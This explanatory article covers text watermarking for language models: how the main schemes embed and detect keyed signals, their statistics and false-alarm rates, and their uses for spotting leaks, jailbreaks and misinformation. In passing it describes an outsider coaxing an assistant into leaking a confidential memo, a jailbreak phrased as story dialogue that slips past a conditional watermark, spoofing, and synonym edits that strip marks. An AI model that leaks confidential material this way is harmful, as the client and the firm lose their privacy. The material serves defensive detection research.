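# Using watermarks to detect data leakage, jailbreaks and misinformation in deployed language models

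## What a watermark is, and three things people want it to detect

A text watermark is a signal in a piece of writing that readers cannot see but a computer can test for using a secret value called the key. In the output of a large language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude, which writes text one small piece at a time), the signal lies in which words the model picked where several would have worked equally well. The watermark adds no characters and changes no formatting.

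Most of the research dates from 2023 or later. By late 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all begun to watermark text from their products. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text detectable by machine. The law is concerned with whether a machine produced the text, but many people also want a watermark to reveal that protected or confidential text has leaked through a model, that someone has used a jailbreak to get harmful material from a model, or that someone is using generated text to mislead the public. In each case the detector finds only the watermark. Establishing a violation takes further steps, several of which have little to do with statistics.

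### How a model picks its words

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, called tokens. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 tokens or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The draw is called sampling, and a random number ordinarily determines which token is chosen.

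The random draw matters more for some words than for others. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "overcast" and "grey" are likely continuations, and few readers would care which one they got. But after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits. Entropy measures this freedom. It is high where many tokens are plausible and close to zero where one token is nearly certain. A text watermark needs some entropy because it works by steering which token is chosen.

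To steer the choice, the software replaces the arbitrary random number with one it computes from the key and the last few words. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at an agreed place, instead of rolling dice. The game plays out just as it would have with dice, but someone who has a record of the moves and thinks to compare them with pi can work out afterwards where they came from.

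A reader without the key notices nothing because the watermark favours different words under different keys. Xiang Li, first author of the paper on OpenAI's watermark textGrain, gave a simplified example in an interview with Fan Xiaoli, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). Suppose a model is equally likely to continue a sentence about the weather with "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the chance is still 50%, so there is no general lean towards "warm" to spot. The key in use does create a lean, and a person who holds that key knows its direction.

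### Testing for the key

The holder of a key can work out which tokens the key favoured at each position in a finished text. The simplest detectors count how many of the text's tokens were favoured. This count is meaningful only when compared with the count expected under the null hypothesis, which is that a person or model wrote the text without any knowledge of the key.

If the key favours half the vocabulary at each step, then under the null hypothesis every token is a coin toss. A text of 100 tokens should contain about 50 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 5. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *g* are favoured, the z-score gives the distance from the expected count in standard deviations:

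z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, tests two machine-written continuations of an encyclopedia entry on the diamondback terrapin, using the "green list" method of choosing favoured tokens. The unmarked continuation has 51 favoured tokens out of 91, a z-score of 1.15. The watermarked one has 72 out of 100, a z-score of 4.4. Each score corresponds to a p-value, the probability of scoring at least that high if the null hypothesis is true. The p-value for the unmarked text is 0.124, so about one unmarked text in eight would score at least that high by chance. For the watermarked text, the p-value is about five in a million.

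That last figure is the rate at which unmarked texts score this high, not the probability that this passage is unmarked. To work out that probability, one also has to know how common marked text is in the collection the passage came from.

To turn scores into verdicts, someone has to set a threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a z-score of 4, which an unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. That is the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked items that the detector wrongly flags. The detection rate is the share of marked items that it correctly flags, and the figure is worth little without the false-positive rate beside it, since a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. (Some authors report the misses instead. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, use the false-negative rate, which is one minus the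 detection rate.)

Both rates depend on the text as well as on the method. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens each, their detector caught 98.4% at the threshold of 4, and every miss was in the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy. Length also matters. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 80% of 200-token passages watermarked with OpenAI's textGrain are detected at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Fan gives about 95% for 400-token passages, with psychology texts as the example. All these results are for unedited model output.

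### Canaries, fingerprints, metadata and style detectors

*SoK* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) defines a watermark as a generator that produces text from a prompt, a function that puts the mark in, and a detector that decides whether a given text carries it. This definition fits output watermarks, which mark everything a model writes. In a wider sense, the word also covers marks that somebody adds to documents before any model reads them, and marks in the internal numbers that a model computes. All of these have a hidden signal and a test that uses a key to detect it.

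A canary, which is simpler than a watermark, is a unique string or record that an owner plants in a collection, such as an invented customer whose address appears nowhere else. If that customer turns up on another website, the collection has leaked. One exact match is enough to show this without statistics, but changing a few characters can defeat the search. A watermark spreads its evidence over many choices, so it can still be detected after some of them are lost. The two categories overlap, because a random string in a document can serve as a canary if the owner searches for it and as a data watermark if the owner tests a model for traces of it.

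An output watermark identifies text, but it can also serve as a model fingerprint, which identifies a model. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, consider a company that releases an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) under a licence that forbids commercial use, and then suspects that a paid service is running it. The usual fingerprint is a peculiar reply that the company trains the model to give to a secret query. The company later sends the query to the suspect service and looks for the reply. Gloaguen and colleagues instead train the model to watermark its text in only one domain, which is French in most of their experiments. The owner sends the service up to a thousand French queries and tests the combined replies for the watermark. Zhang and Koushanfar (2024), in *Watermarking Large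 Language Models and the Generated Content*, use the term differently. They treat fingerprinting as a kind of watermarking in which each distributed copy of a model gets its own mark, so that the owner can tell the copies apart.

Signed metadata is stored alongside the content. The main standard, C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), attaches a cryptographically signed note to a file. The note can record which tool made the file and when, according to an OpenAI help page about images. Camera manufacturers use the same standard for photographs. Puccetti regards a digital signature as fully reliable where it is present, because nobody can forge it without the signer's private key, but also as easy to remove. Taking a screenshot removes it. Text pasted from a chat window into an email has no file to carry the note, which is a large part of the case for putting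 a mark in the words themselves.

Style detectors guess from the style of a text whether a model wrote it. Anthropic names Pangram as an example and says such software can pick up habits like a fondness for the word "quietly". In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) rightly distinguish between inferring that a text resembles model output and detecting a watermark that somebody deliberately embedded. The difference affects how far one can trust the error rates. A watermark's false-positive rate can be calculated, because the randomness of the key supplies the null hypothesis, at least if the scheme behaves as designed. A style detector's rate must be measured on samples of human writing, and it may not hold for the next sample. Li Chen and Kim make this complaint about DetectGPT and GPTZero, whose error rates vary with writing style, topic and length.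 The great advantage of style detectors is that they need no cooperation from whoever ran the model.

### Where the mark sits for each purpose

A watermark usually has to be in the data to detect a leak of that data. But people use "data leakage" for at least three different events, and a mark that detects one may be useless for detecting another.

One use is detecting unauthorised training, where a developer trains a model on documents collected without permission. The owner objects to the use itself, even if the model never repeats a sentence. Determining whether a given text was in a model's training data is called membership inference. This is hard because a model can assign high probability to a text it never saw if the text is ordinary. A data watermark can avoid this problem. Before publishing, the owner draws many patterns at random, adds one of them to the documents and keeps the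 rest private. A model that never trained on the documents is no more likely to give the highest probability to the published pattern than to any of the private ones. If the published pattern ranks first among 1,000, the p-value is one in 1,000.

An output watermark can sometimes do the same job. Dang and colleagues describe a rival who sends prompts to a commercial model, collects the answers and trains a cheaper imitation on them. If the answers are watermarked, the provider can test whether the imitation's text contains traces of the watermark.

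Separately, a model can reproduce part of its training data nearly word for word, such as a newspaper article or a patient's record, even when the developer had every right to train on the material. Output watermarks are weakest on this memorised text, because they work by influencing the choice of each token, and a model that is reciting has almost no freedom in that choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the passages their detector missed typically involved memorisation. Only a signal already in the source text, such as a canary, is likely to appear in the output.

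In the third event, an assistant discloses private material that a company gave it to use while running. This could be a contract, a customer's file, or the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model. The person who receives it has no right to it. This leak does not involve training on the material, so any watermark has to be in the material itself and survive any changes the assistant makes when disclosing it.

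Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A conditional watermark, which the model produces only when its output falls in a chosen class, could detect them. The French fingerprint shows that training can confine a watermark to one class. Gloaguen and colleagues trained each model to match a watermarked version of its original self on French text and the unwatermarked original on other text. If the chosen class were harmful instructions instead of French, a detected watermark would be evidence of a jailbreak. Because the behaviour is in the model's parameters, it also remains when someone downloads the model, whereas an ordinary output watermark depends on sampling software that the new user can leave out.

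Detecting misinformation requires a mark on all generated text, because nobody can reliably train a model to mark only its falsehoods. The same paragraph may be fiction in one place and fraud in another. Zhang and Koushanfar list misinformation monitoring among the uses of watermarks and suggest that social media platforms could find and label marked text automatically. Such a label would indicate the content's provenance, meaning where it came from and what processed it, but not whether it is true.

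### From a detected mark to a violation

Whatever the purpose, the argument from a mark to a violation rests on the same six premises:

1. The mark sits where the violation would show.
2. It survives into something that an outsider can observe.
3. Someone who has the detector looks.
4. The detector rarely fires on unmarked items.
5. Nobody else could have put the mark there.
6. The presence of the mark implies a violation.

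If any of the first three fails, a violation goes unnoticed. A failure in any of the other three is worse for the person affected, because it produces a false accusation.

Premise 3 matters because detecting most watermarks requires a secret key, which the company that runs the model generally keeps. Anthropic restricts its text detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). Phan and colleagues point out that when detection is private, outside auditors have to rely on the provider's interface or on its word.

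Premise 4 can fail even with a good test if there are many keys. A provider might want a separate key for each customer to trace a text to its source. But suppose each key's test wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. Someone who tries a hundred independent keys on the same unmarked text will get at least one false positive about 63% of the time.

On premise 5, Dang and colleagues describe spoofing attacks, in which somebody gathers enough marked text to estimate the pattern and then writes new text that passes the test. Puccetti describes an easier attack, in which somebody changes a few words in a genuinely marked passage to alter its meaning without removing the mark. The offending claim then comes from the attacker, even though the provider's model added the mark.

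Which premise matters most depends on the use. A law firm might hide a canary, a meaningless string of letters and digits, in a confidential memo that its assistant can read. An outsider then persuades the assistant to summarise the memo. The summary reveals the sum for which the client is willing to settle, but leaves out the string. The firm's search finds nothing, even though the canary was in the right document and nobody could have mistaken it for anything else. Premise 2 matters most here because the search can work only if the canary survives into the output.

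With a conditional watermark, the problem can start earlier. Suppose a developer trains a model to mark harmful instructions, using examples in plain English prose, and a user then obtains the same instructions as dialogue in a short story. Whether the mark appears depends on whether the model learned to treat such a story as harmful text or as fiction. If the developer used a method like that of Gloaguen and colleagues, with ordinary stories among the texts to be left unmarked, the training may have made the model less likely to mark this one. The problem then lies in premise 1, and a more sensitive detector would not help.

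Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a case in which the first five premises can all hold. A communications team writes a press release itself, then has Claude clean up, translate or format it, and the result may carry an AI mark. The worry is probably overstated for a light clean-up, because nearly all the words are still the team's own and Anthropic expects the corrections to be too few for the detector to register. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a detector could correctly flag the French version of an accurate, human-written press release as Claude's wording, with great confidence. Treating that flag as a sign of misinformation relies on premise 6, which is false in this case. The detector would also miss a dishonest press release that somebody wrote without AI, because it would carry no mark.

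## How a watermark is put into generated text and found again

In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) divide an output watermark into three parts. A seed generator turns the key and the most recent tokens into a number that looks random. A sampling algorithm uses that number to pick the next token. A scoring function measures how well a finished text agrees with the numbers the key produces. Seed generators are similar across schemes, but sampling algorithms differ a good deal, and they largely determine how much the watermark harms the model's performance and how much text a detector needs.

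A detector needs neither the prompt nor the model to find a watermark, even though the model's probabilities depend on the whole conversation. Scott Aaronson explains in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that the mark favours certain short runs of tokens whatever the prompt was. Anyone with the key can work out which runs those are from the text alone.

### The green list

The green-list method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, is the easiest to work through by hand. To produce each token, the software goes through these steps:

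1. It feeds the previous token and the key into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary and marks a share γ (gamma) of the tokens green. The rest are red.
3. It adds a constant δ (delta) to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. It converts the raw scores into probabilities as usual and draws a token.

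Adding δ to a token's raw score multiplies its weight by e^δ before the software rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. If "warm" and "cold" each have a 50% chance and only "warm" is green, the chance of "warm" rises to 88%. If "Obama" has a 99% chance after "Barack" and is red, while every alternative is green, its chance falls only to 93%. The boost therefore affects the choice of token mainly where the model has several good options.

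Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered a stricter rule that bans all red tokens. A detector can then recognise watermarked text from as few as 16 tokens, but the rule sometimes prevents the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

The detector repeats the first two steps for every token in the finished text and counts how many are green. The formula in the previous section assumed that half the vocabulary was green. For any share γ, with G green tokens out of T, it becomes:

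z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a 200-token text with a green share of 0.25, chance would give 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, the z-score is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9, and an unmarked text would score that high about five times in ten million. A detector can find a strong watermark in much less text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues print a 36-token passage with 28 green tokens, where chance would give 9.

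Repetition can inflate the count of green tokens. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name 40 times gains 40 green tokens from a single coincidence. The detector can avoid this by counting each distinct pair of tokens only once.

The green list has the drawback of changing what the model tends to write, even on average over all possible keys. The "warm" and "cold" example doesn't show this, because the two words start out equally likely and the keys that favour one balance the keys that favour the other. Suppose instead that "overcast" has a 90% chance and "grey" has 10%, with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green. When both words are green or neither is, their chances stay the same. When only "overcast" is green, its chance rises to about 98.5%, and when only "grey" is green, the chance of "overcast" falls to about 55%. The average over the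 four cases is 83%, so the method makes the model's preferred word less likely overall.

### Changing only the source of randomness

Aaronson had already found a way around this at OpenAI in the fall of 2022. His method, described in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces only the random draw with one computed from a key. It is called Gumbel sampling, after a probability distribution that statisticians use for the same trick.

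For each candidate token v, the software computes a number R_v between 0 and 1 from the key and the last few tokens. If the model gives v the probability p_v, the software picks the token with the largest value of:

R_v^(1/p_v)

Suppose the model gives "warm" a probability of 0.5, "cold" 0.3 and "mild" 0.2, and the key yields 0.40, 0.85 and 0.60 for them. The results are 0.16 for "warm", 0.58 for "cold" and 0.08 for "mild", so the software writes "cold". An unlikely token can be chosen, but only if its number is very close to 1.

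This gives each token exactly the probability the model assigned it. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) explains why by describing the choice as a race. Each token v runs down a lane of length −ln R_v at speed p_v, and the first to finish appears in the text. If the numbers R_v are uniformly random, the lane lengths follow an exponential distribution, and a token's chance of winning is exactly its speed. Over all keys, "cold" therefore appears after this text 30% of the time.

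To test a text, the detector recomputes R for each token and adds up the scores −ln(1 − R). "Cold" scores 1.9 in the example. In unmarked text R is random and the score averages 1, so a text of T tokens should total about T, with a standard deviation of √T. Marked text scores higher because the watermark tends to select tokens with high values of R. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype, and Aaronson reports that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal.

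Aaronson also considered the simpler alternative of storing everything the model writes and searching the archive later. It would be hard to answer such a search without revealing something about how other customers used the model. A match might also be weak evidence that the text came from the model, since a list of the first hundred prime numbers, for example, would be in the archive but also in many other places.

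Google's SynthID-Text uses the same kind of keyed randomness but picks each token through a tournament. In a three-round example from Dathathri and colleagues, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats, and pairs them at random. A function computed from the key and the last four tokens gives every token a 0 or a 1. The token with the higher value in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. A second function decides the next round and a third decides the final, and the winner is added to the text. The detector recomputes all these values for the finished text and averages them. The average should be about one half for unmarked text.

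One round with the "overcast" and "grey" example shows why this avoids the green list's distortion. If the key gives "overcast" the higher value, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", which happens 1% of the time, so "overcast" has a 99% chance. If the key gives "grey" the higher value, "overcast" wins only when both candidates are "overcast", which happens 81% of the time. If the key gives the two words equal values, the chance of "overcast" stays at 90%. The average over the four equally likely cases is 90%, the same as the model's original probability. With three or more competitors in each match, the watermark is stronger, but the average no longer matches that probability.

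Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each round adds evidence but also uses up some of the freedom in the choice, so the later rounds add less and less. (Thirty rounds would nominally need over a billion candidates per token. In practice the software can work out the effect of each round on the probabilities directly.)

Google then tested the scheme on live traffic, comparing user feedback across nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini assistant. The watermark did not lower users' ratings, and benchmarks and side-by-side human ratings showed no loss of quality either. This is good evidence about the quality of single responses but weaker evidence about variety, because someone who rates one answer can't tell whether other people are getting similar ones. According to Simons (2026), in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, Anthropic built Claude's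 watermark on SynthID-Text too.

### What "distortion-free" promises

Researchers call Gumbel sampling and the two-competitor tournament distortion-free, non-distortionary or unbiased. Dathathri and colleagues complain that these words have had several meanings, and set out definitions of increasing strength. The weakest covers one token at a time. For every possible text so far and every token v, the chance that the watermarked software picks v, averaged over all keys, must equal the model's own probability p_v:

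average over keys of P_key(v | text so far) = p_v

The next definition applies the same requirement to a whole response, which is harder to satisfy because the same few words often recur. Suppose a recipe contains the phrase "add a pinch of" five times and the software computes its random numbers from the last four tokens. The same numbers come up all five times and tend to favour the same ingredient. Averaged over keys, each ingredient still has the right chance in each place, but recipes that call for cumin five times become too common. The usual fix, repeated context masking, is to go back to ordinary random draws whenever a run of tokens recurs, which leaves the tokens drawn that way without a watermark.

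The definition helps settle an argument that followed Anthropic's announcement of its watermark. Readers of Aaronson's post brought up the technology blogger John Gruber, who did not see how word choices could carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning of the prose. Aaronson replied that there was never an original text to damage, because the software would have picked one of many possible texts at random anyway. He is right about a single response from a distortion-free scheme, but Gruber's worry applies to the green list, which shifts the probabilities.

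Plain Gumbel sampling matches the model's token probabilities when averaged over all keys, but a company that uses one key doesn't get that average. The key and the text so far completely determine the next token, so anyone who sends the same prompt to the same model gets the same reply, word for word. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 compares this to a cook who picks dishes by a secret code. Averaged over all codes, every dish comes up as often as the menu says it should, but a customer who repeats an order gets the same dish until the cook changes the code (机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026)).

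This is a problem for anyone who wants ten different slogans, or who has a model attempt a problem many times and keeps the best attempt. SynthID-Text is less affected because it draws new candidates each time, though Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it still makes responses somewhat more alike. Aaronson credits the computer scientists Christ, Gunn and Zamir with a stronger theoretical solution, whose output is cryptographically indistinguishable from unmarked text. The schemes that companies released in 2026 don't meet that standard, but are designed to control how much variety is lost.

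### textGrain: a budget for lost freedom

OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, uses entropy to measure how much freedom a model loses in choosing its next token once the watermark's key is fixed. The operator sets a budget β (beta) between 0 and 1, which is the largest share of each choice's entropy that the watermark may use up on average. At β = 0 there is no watermark. As β rises, the signal gets stronger and repeated answers become more alike.

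机器之心 retells the worked example in OpenAI's technical report. The text so far is "The morning was", and the model gives "warm" a probability of 0.30, "cold" 0.25, "mild" 0.15, and "calm", "sunny" and "bright" 0.10 each.

The software first uses the key and the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into random blocks. Here they are {warm, calm} with a total probability of 0.40, {cold, sunny} with 0.35 and {mild, bright} with 0.25. It then draws up a table with a row for each block and a number of equally likely columns, and the key assigns a random score to every cell. The software spreads each block's probability along its row so that as much as possible falls in cells with high scores. It has to keep every row and column total unchanged, which makes the scheme unbiased, and it has to stay within the budget. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*,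 write that last condition as:

D_KL(π ‖ P × U) ≤ β H(P)

Here π is the filled-in table, and P × U is the table that would result if the key had no influence. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and H(P) is the entropy of the model's original probabilities. The divergence equals the entropy that the model loses on average once the key is fixed.

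Next, the key selects one column, which in the example gives the three blocks chances of 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27. The software then makes two ordinary random draws. It picks a block using these chances, then a word within that block according to the words' original proportions, and the result is "cold". The chance of "cold" had risen from 25% to about 49%, while that of "warm" had fallen from 30% to 3%. The entropy of the choice fell by about a fifth, from 2.43 bits to 1.96. Because the two draws are made anew each time, the same prompt might produce "sunny" or "mild" next time.

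The detector looks up the random number behind the cell that each token fell in and scores it just as Aaronson's detector would.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that this variety makes textGrain harder to detect on predictable text. In a long, unedited text of n tokens, Gumbel sampling remains detectable in principle as long as the model's uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of its most likely token, shrinks more slowly than 1/n as n grows. For textGrain, the uncertainty must shrink more slowly than 1/√n. At 10,000 tokens, these limits are roughly one in 10,000 and one in 100, though the theorem concerns the limit of very long texts, so these figures only indicate the scale. They trace the loss to the small, fixed number of columns rather than to the budget, and construct a toy scheme that gives up the same entropy but remains detectable where textGrain does not.

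The table also takes time to compute. Sander and colleagues measured 1 to 3 milliseconds per token for their own implementation, and 0.2 to 0.4 for a stripped-down one.

### Keyrings and TextOrca: several hidden keys

Another way to restore variety is to use more than one key. TextSeal (Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) in effect chooses between two keys at random for each token. The text doesn't record which key was used, so the detector has to average the scores for both. That halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2. Meta's TextSeal2 avoids this loss by blending the two keys into a single virtual key that influences every token. It then mixes in some fresh noise for variety, a technique from another scheme, AutoMark.

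Mistral, a French AI company, published its own solution on 2 December 2026. *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a system that holds several keyrings, each with several keys, secretly picks one keyring for each request, and chooses tokens by Gumbel sampling. Two people who send the same prompt will probably get different keyrings and therefore different replies. Because each reply uses only one keyring, its evidence is not divided as it is in TextSeal. Mistral tried between 1 and 64 keyrings. Adding keyrings makes replies more varied, but it also creates more patterns that unmarked text could match by chance. A detector that simply tried 64 keyrings one after another would have to hold each test to a false-positive rate of about 0.0016% to keep the overall rate at 0.1%.

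The detector, TextOrca, groups tokens by probability and weights the groups differently, so that near-certain tokens do not obscure the informative ones. It computes p-values with an exact formula, whereas other weighted detectors often have to approximate them or calibrate them on sample texts. The formula exists because each token's score follows an exponential distribution in unmarked text, and the distribution of a weighted sum of such scores is known. The p-values are also conservative, meaning that the true chance of a false positive is no higher than the stated one. Mistral had the proofs checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

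At a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, Mistral reports detecting 91 to 95% of watermarked responses of 256 tokens. It compared the methods at the same cost in variety and found Keyrings ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. Meta ran a similar comparison on 200-token answers from the model Qwen3.5-9B, also at 0.1%, and there TextSeal2 did best, or tied for best. Keyrings did not yet exist. Meta's results also show how much depends on the way a company serves its model:

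| Method | Detected, ordinary generation | Detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together and replaces the first one it rejects. In Meta's experiments, these replacement tokens made up about a third of the text. In most schemes, replacement tokens either lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. textGrain handles them with its own procedure, which raised its figure to 84% but made generation about 5% less efficient.

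Each company's method won the comparison that the company ran itself, so the ranking of the top methods is weak evidence of which is best. The more useful finding is that several methods can now detect about nine in ten unedited answers of this length at a strict false-positive rate, while preserving much of the variety in the model's output. In OpenAI's own tests, textGrain had a lower detection rate at this length, 80%, even at a looser false-positive rate, but the texts and the strength of the watermark may both have differed from Meta's.

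### Why short and predictable passages carry little signal

Every watermarking method needs entropy, or uncertainty about which token comes next. Sander and colleagues prove that a distortion-free watermark cannot gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes from the choice of that token, so a token that was already certain provides no evidence.

With Gumbel sampling, a token that had one chance in n of being picked has an average score of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. A token that was certain to be picked averages 1, the same as chance gives. A token with one chance in two averages 1.5, and one with one chance in ten averages 2.9. The table below applies this formula to two sentences. The probabilities on the right are from OpenAI's example, and those on the left are assumed for illustration.

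| | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Text so far | "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" | "The morning was" |
| Next token | "dog" 99%, one other token 1% | "warm" 30%, "cold" 25%, "mild" 15%, three others 10% each |
| Entropy | 0.08 bits | 2.43 bits |
| Average score (chance gives 1) | 1.05 | 2.36 |
| Choices needed to average four standard deviations above chance | about 6,900 | about 9 |

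The last row differs so much because the signal grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. If each token carries half as much signal, the detector needs four times as many tokens.

In real prose, some words could easily have been different and others could not. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives an example paragraph of 55 words in which only eight could easily have been different. Seven of those eight match the key in the marked version, compared with four in ordinary text. If each word has an even chance of matching, an unmarked paragraph would have at least seven matches about once in 28 tries. Ten such paragraphs with 70 matches out of 80 would have a z-score of 6.7, which is far too high to explain by luck. The same density of marking can therefore be close to conclusive in an essay but worthless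 in a short message.

Factual answers leave less room for a watermark because dates, names and quantities have to be right, and Google's *SynthID* documentation lists them as a weakness. Mathematics leaves even less, because there are very few ways to write a step in a formula or derivation, and Fan reports that detection is clearly weaker there. Aaronson points out that the token after "2+2=" has almost no entropy, so the watermark doesn't change it and the answer carries no mark.

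Code is harder to generalise about. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard loop that sums a list of numbers, which nobody could attribute because a human programmer and a model would type practically the same characters. Aaronson thinks most code still has plenty of entropy, since programmers choose variable names and spacing and can write either c=a+b or c=b+a. Both are probably right about the code they have in mind, because a full program contains many more small choices than a single routine function. Code is also repetitive, and since a detector counts each repeated run of tokens only once, a file may hold less evidence than its length suggests.

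Entropy also depends on the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that it tends to be lower in larger models and that training on human feedback can lower it further. A watermark that works well on one model may therefore need longer passages to be detected in its successor's text, even with the same key and detector.

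## False alarms, editing, removal and forgery

A detector has two error rates, one for marked text and one for unmarked text. The probability that a flagged passage is marked depends on both rates and on how common marked text is.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a platform scans 1,000,000 passages, of which 10,000 carry a watermark. Its detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 8,000 watermarked passages and 9,900 of the 990,000 unmarked ones, so only about 45% of the flagged passages carry a watermark.

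Before the test, the odds that a passage is marked are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies these odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 80 here, so they become 80 to 99. If half the passages were marked, the odds would start at 1 to 1 and rise to 80 to 1, so the same flag would be right about 99% of the time.

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% removes nine in ten false alarms. If the detection rate stayed at 80%, 89% of flags would then be correct. But lowering the false-positive rate requires a higher threshold, so the detector will miss some marked passages it used to catch. The last row of the table shows the estimated loss, assuming that the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of the same width.

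| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Marks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 80% (if unchanged) | 8,000 | 990 | 89% | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 53% (estimated) | 5,300 | 990 | 84% | 4,700 |

Lowering the false-positive rate reduces detection less for longer passages. Under the same assumption, a detector that catches 95% of them at a false-positive rate of 1% still catches about 81% at 0.1%.

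Google's detector for SynthID-Text has two thresholds and labels a passage that scores between them "uncertain". This label doesn't make the evidence any stronger, but it means the operator doesn't have to classify a borderline passage as watermarked or unwatermarked.

OpenAI had a watermark detector in 2024 but chose not to release it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the company worried about even a low false-positive rate across large volumes of text. It also feared that the detector would unfairly affect non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. A lower false-positive rate would not help them, because their text would contain the watermark.

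### What editing does to the signal

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as still an early technology with significant limitations. The textGrain detection rates given earlier, about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, are for psychology texts at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that OpenAI described the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower".

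Editing reduced detection far more than shortening did. In a separate test on 400-token texts, OpenAI's detector caught 92% before any edits. Fan reports that the rate fell to 66% when the testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. If every marked passage in the million-passage example had been through the heavier edit, the platform would get 1,700 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, so only 15% of its flags would be right.

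The fall is steep partly because changing one token also spoils the evidence from the next few. The detector uses the tokens just before each position to work out which tokens the key favoured there. A token's evidence therefore survives only if that token and the preceding ones used in the calculation are all unchanged. The table gives the share of tokens that meet this condition if edits fall at random.

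| Preceding tokens used | Evidence intact after changing 10% of tokens | Evidence intact after changing 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 75% |
| 1 | 81% | 56% |
| 2 | 73% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 59% | 24% |

OpenAI's results fit this pattern. Under the bell-curve assumption, a drop from 92% to 66% means textGrain lost about a quarter of its signal, and a drop to 17% means it lost nearly two thirds.

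A longer text can withstand more editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues work through the worst case for a 1,000-token text under their strict green-list rule, which makes every token green and determines each green list from the one preceding token. Changing 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, because each change affects that token and the next. That leaves 600 green tokens where chance would give 500, a z-score of 6.3, which is still overwhelming evidence of a watermark. The gentler rule that developers would use in practice starts with fewer green tokens, so it withstands less editing.

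Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee study edited text by letting the share of tokens that keep the watermark shrink as the text gets longer. When the model is always quite uncertain about its next token, textGrain and Gumbel sampling can withstand the same amount of editing. On predictable text, more of the watermarked tokens must survive for textGrain than for Gumbel sampling. For a 10,000-token text in which the model's uncertainty is about 10%, the theoretical minimum share of surviving tokens is roughly 3% for Gumbel sampling and 10% for textGrain, although these figures indicate only the scale. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also prove that OpenAI's detector, which adds up the token scores, is less efficient than it could be when a fixed share of the watermark survives. They propose a test that makes better use of the same scores without knowing how much of the text was changed.

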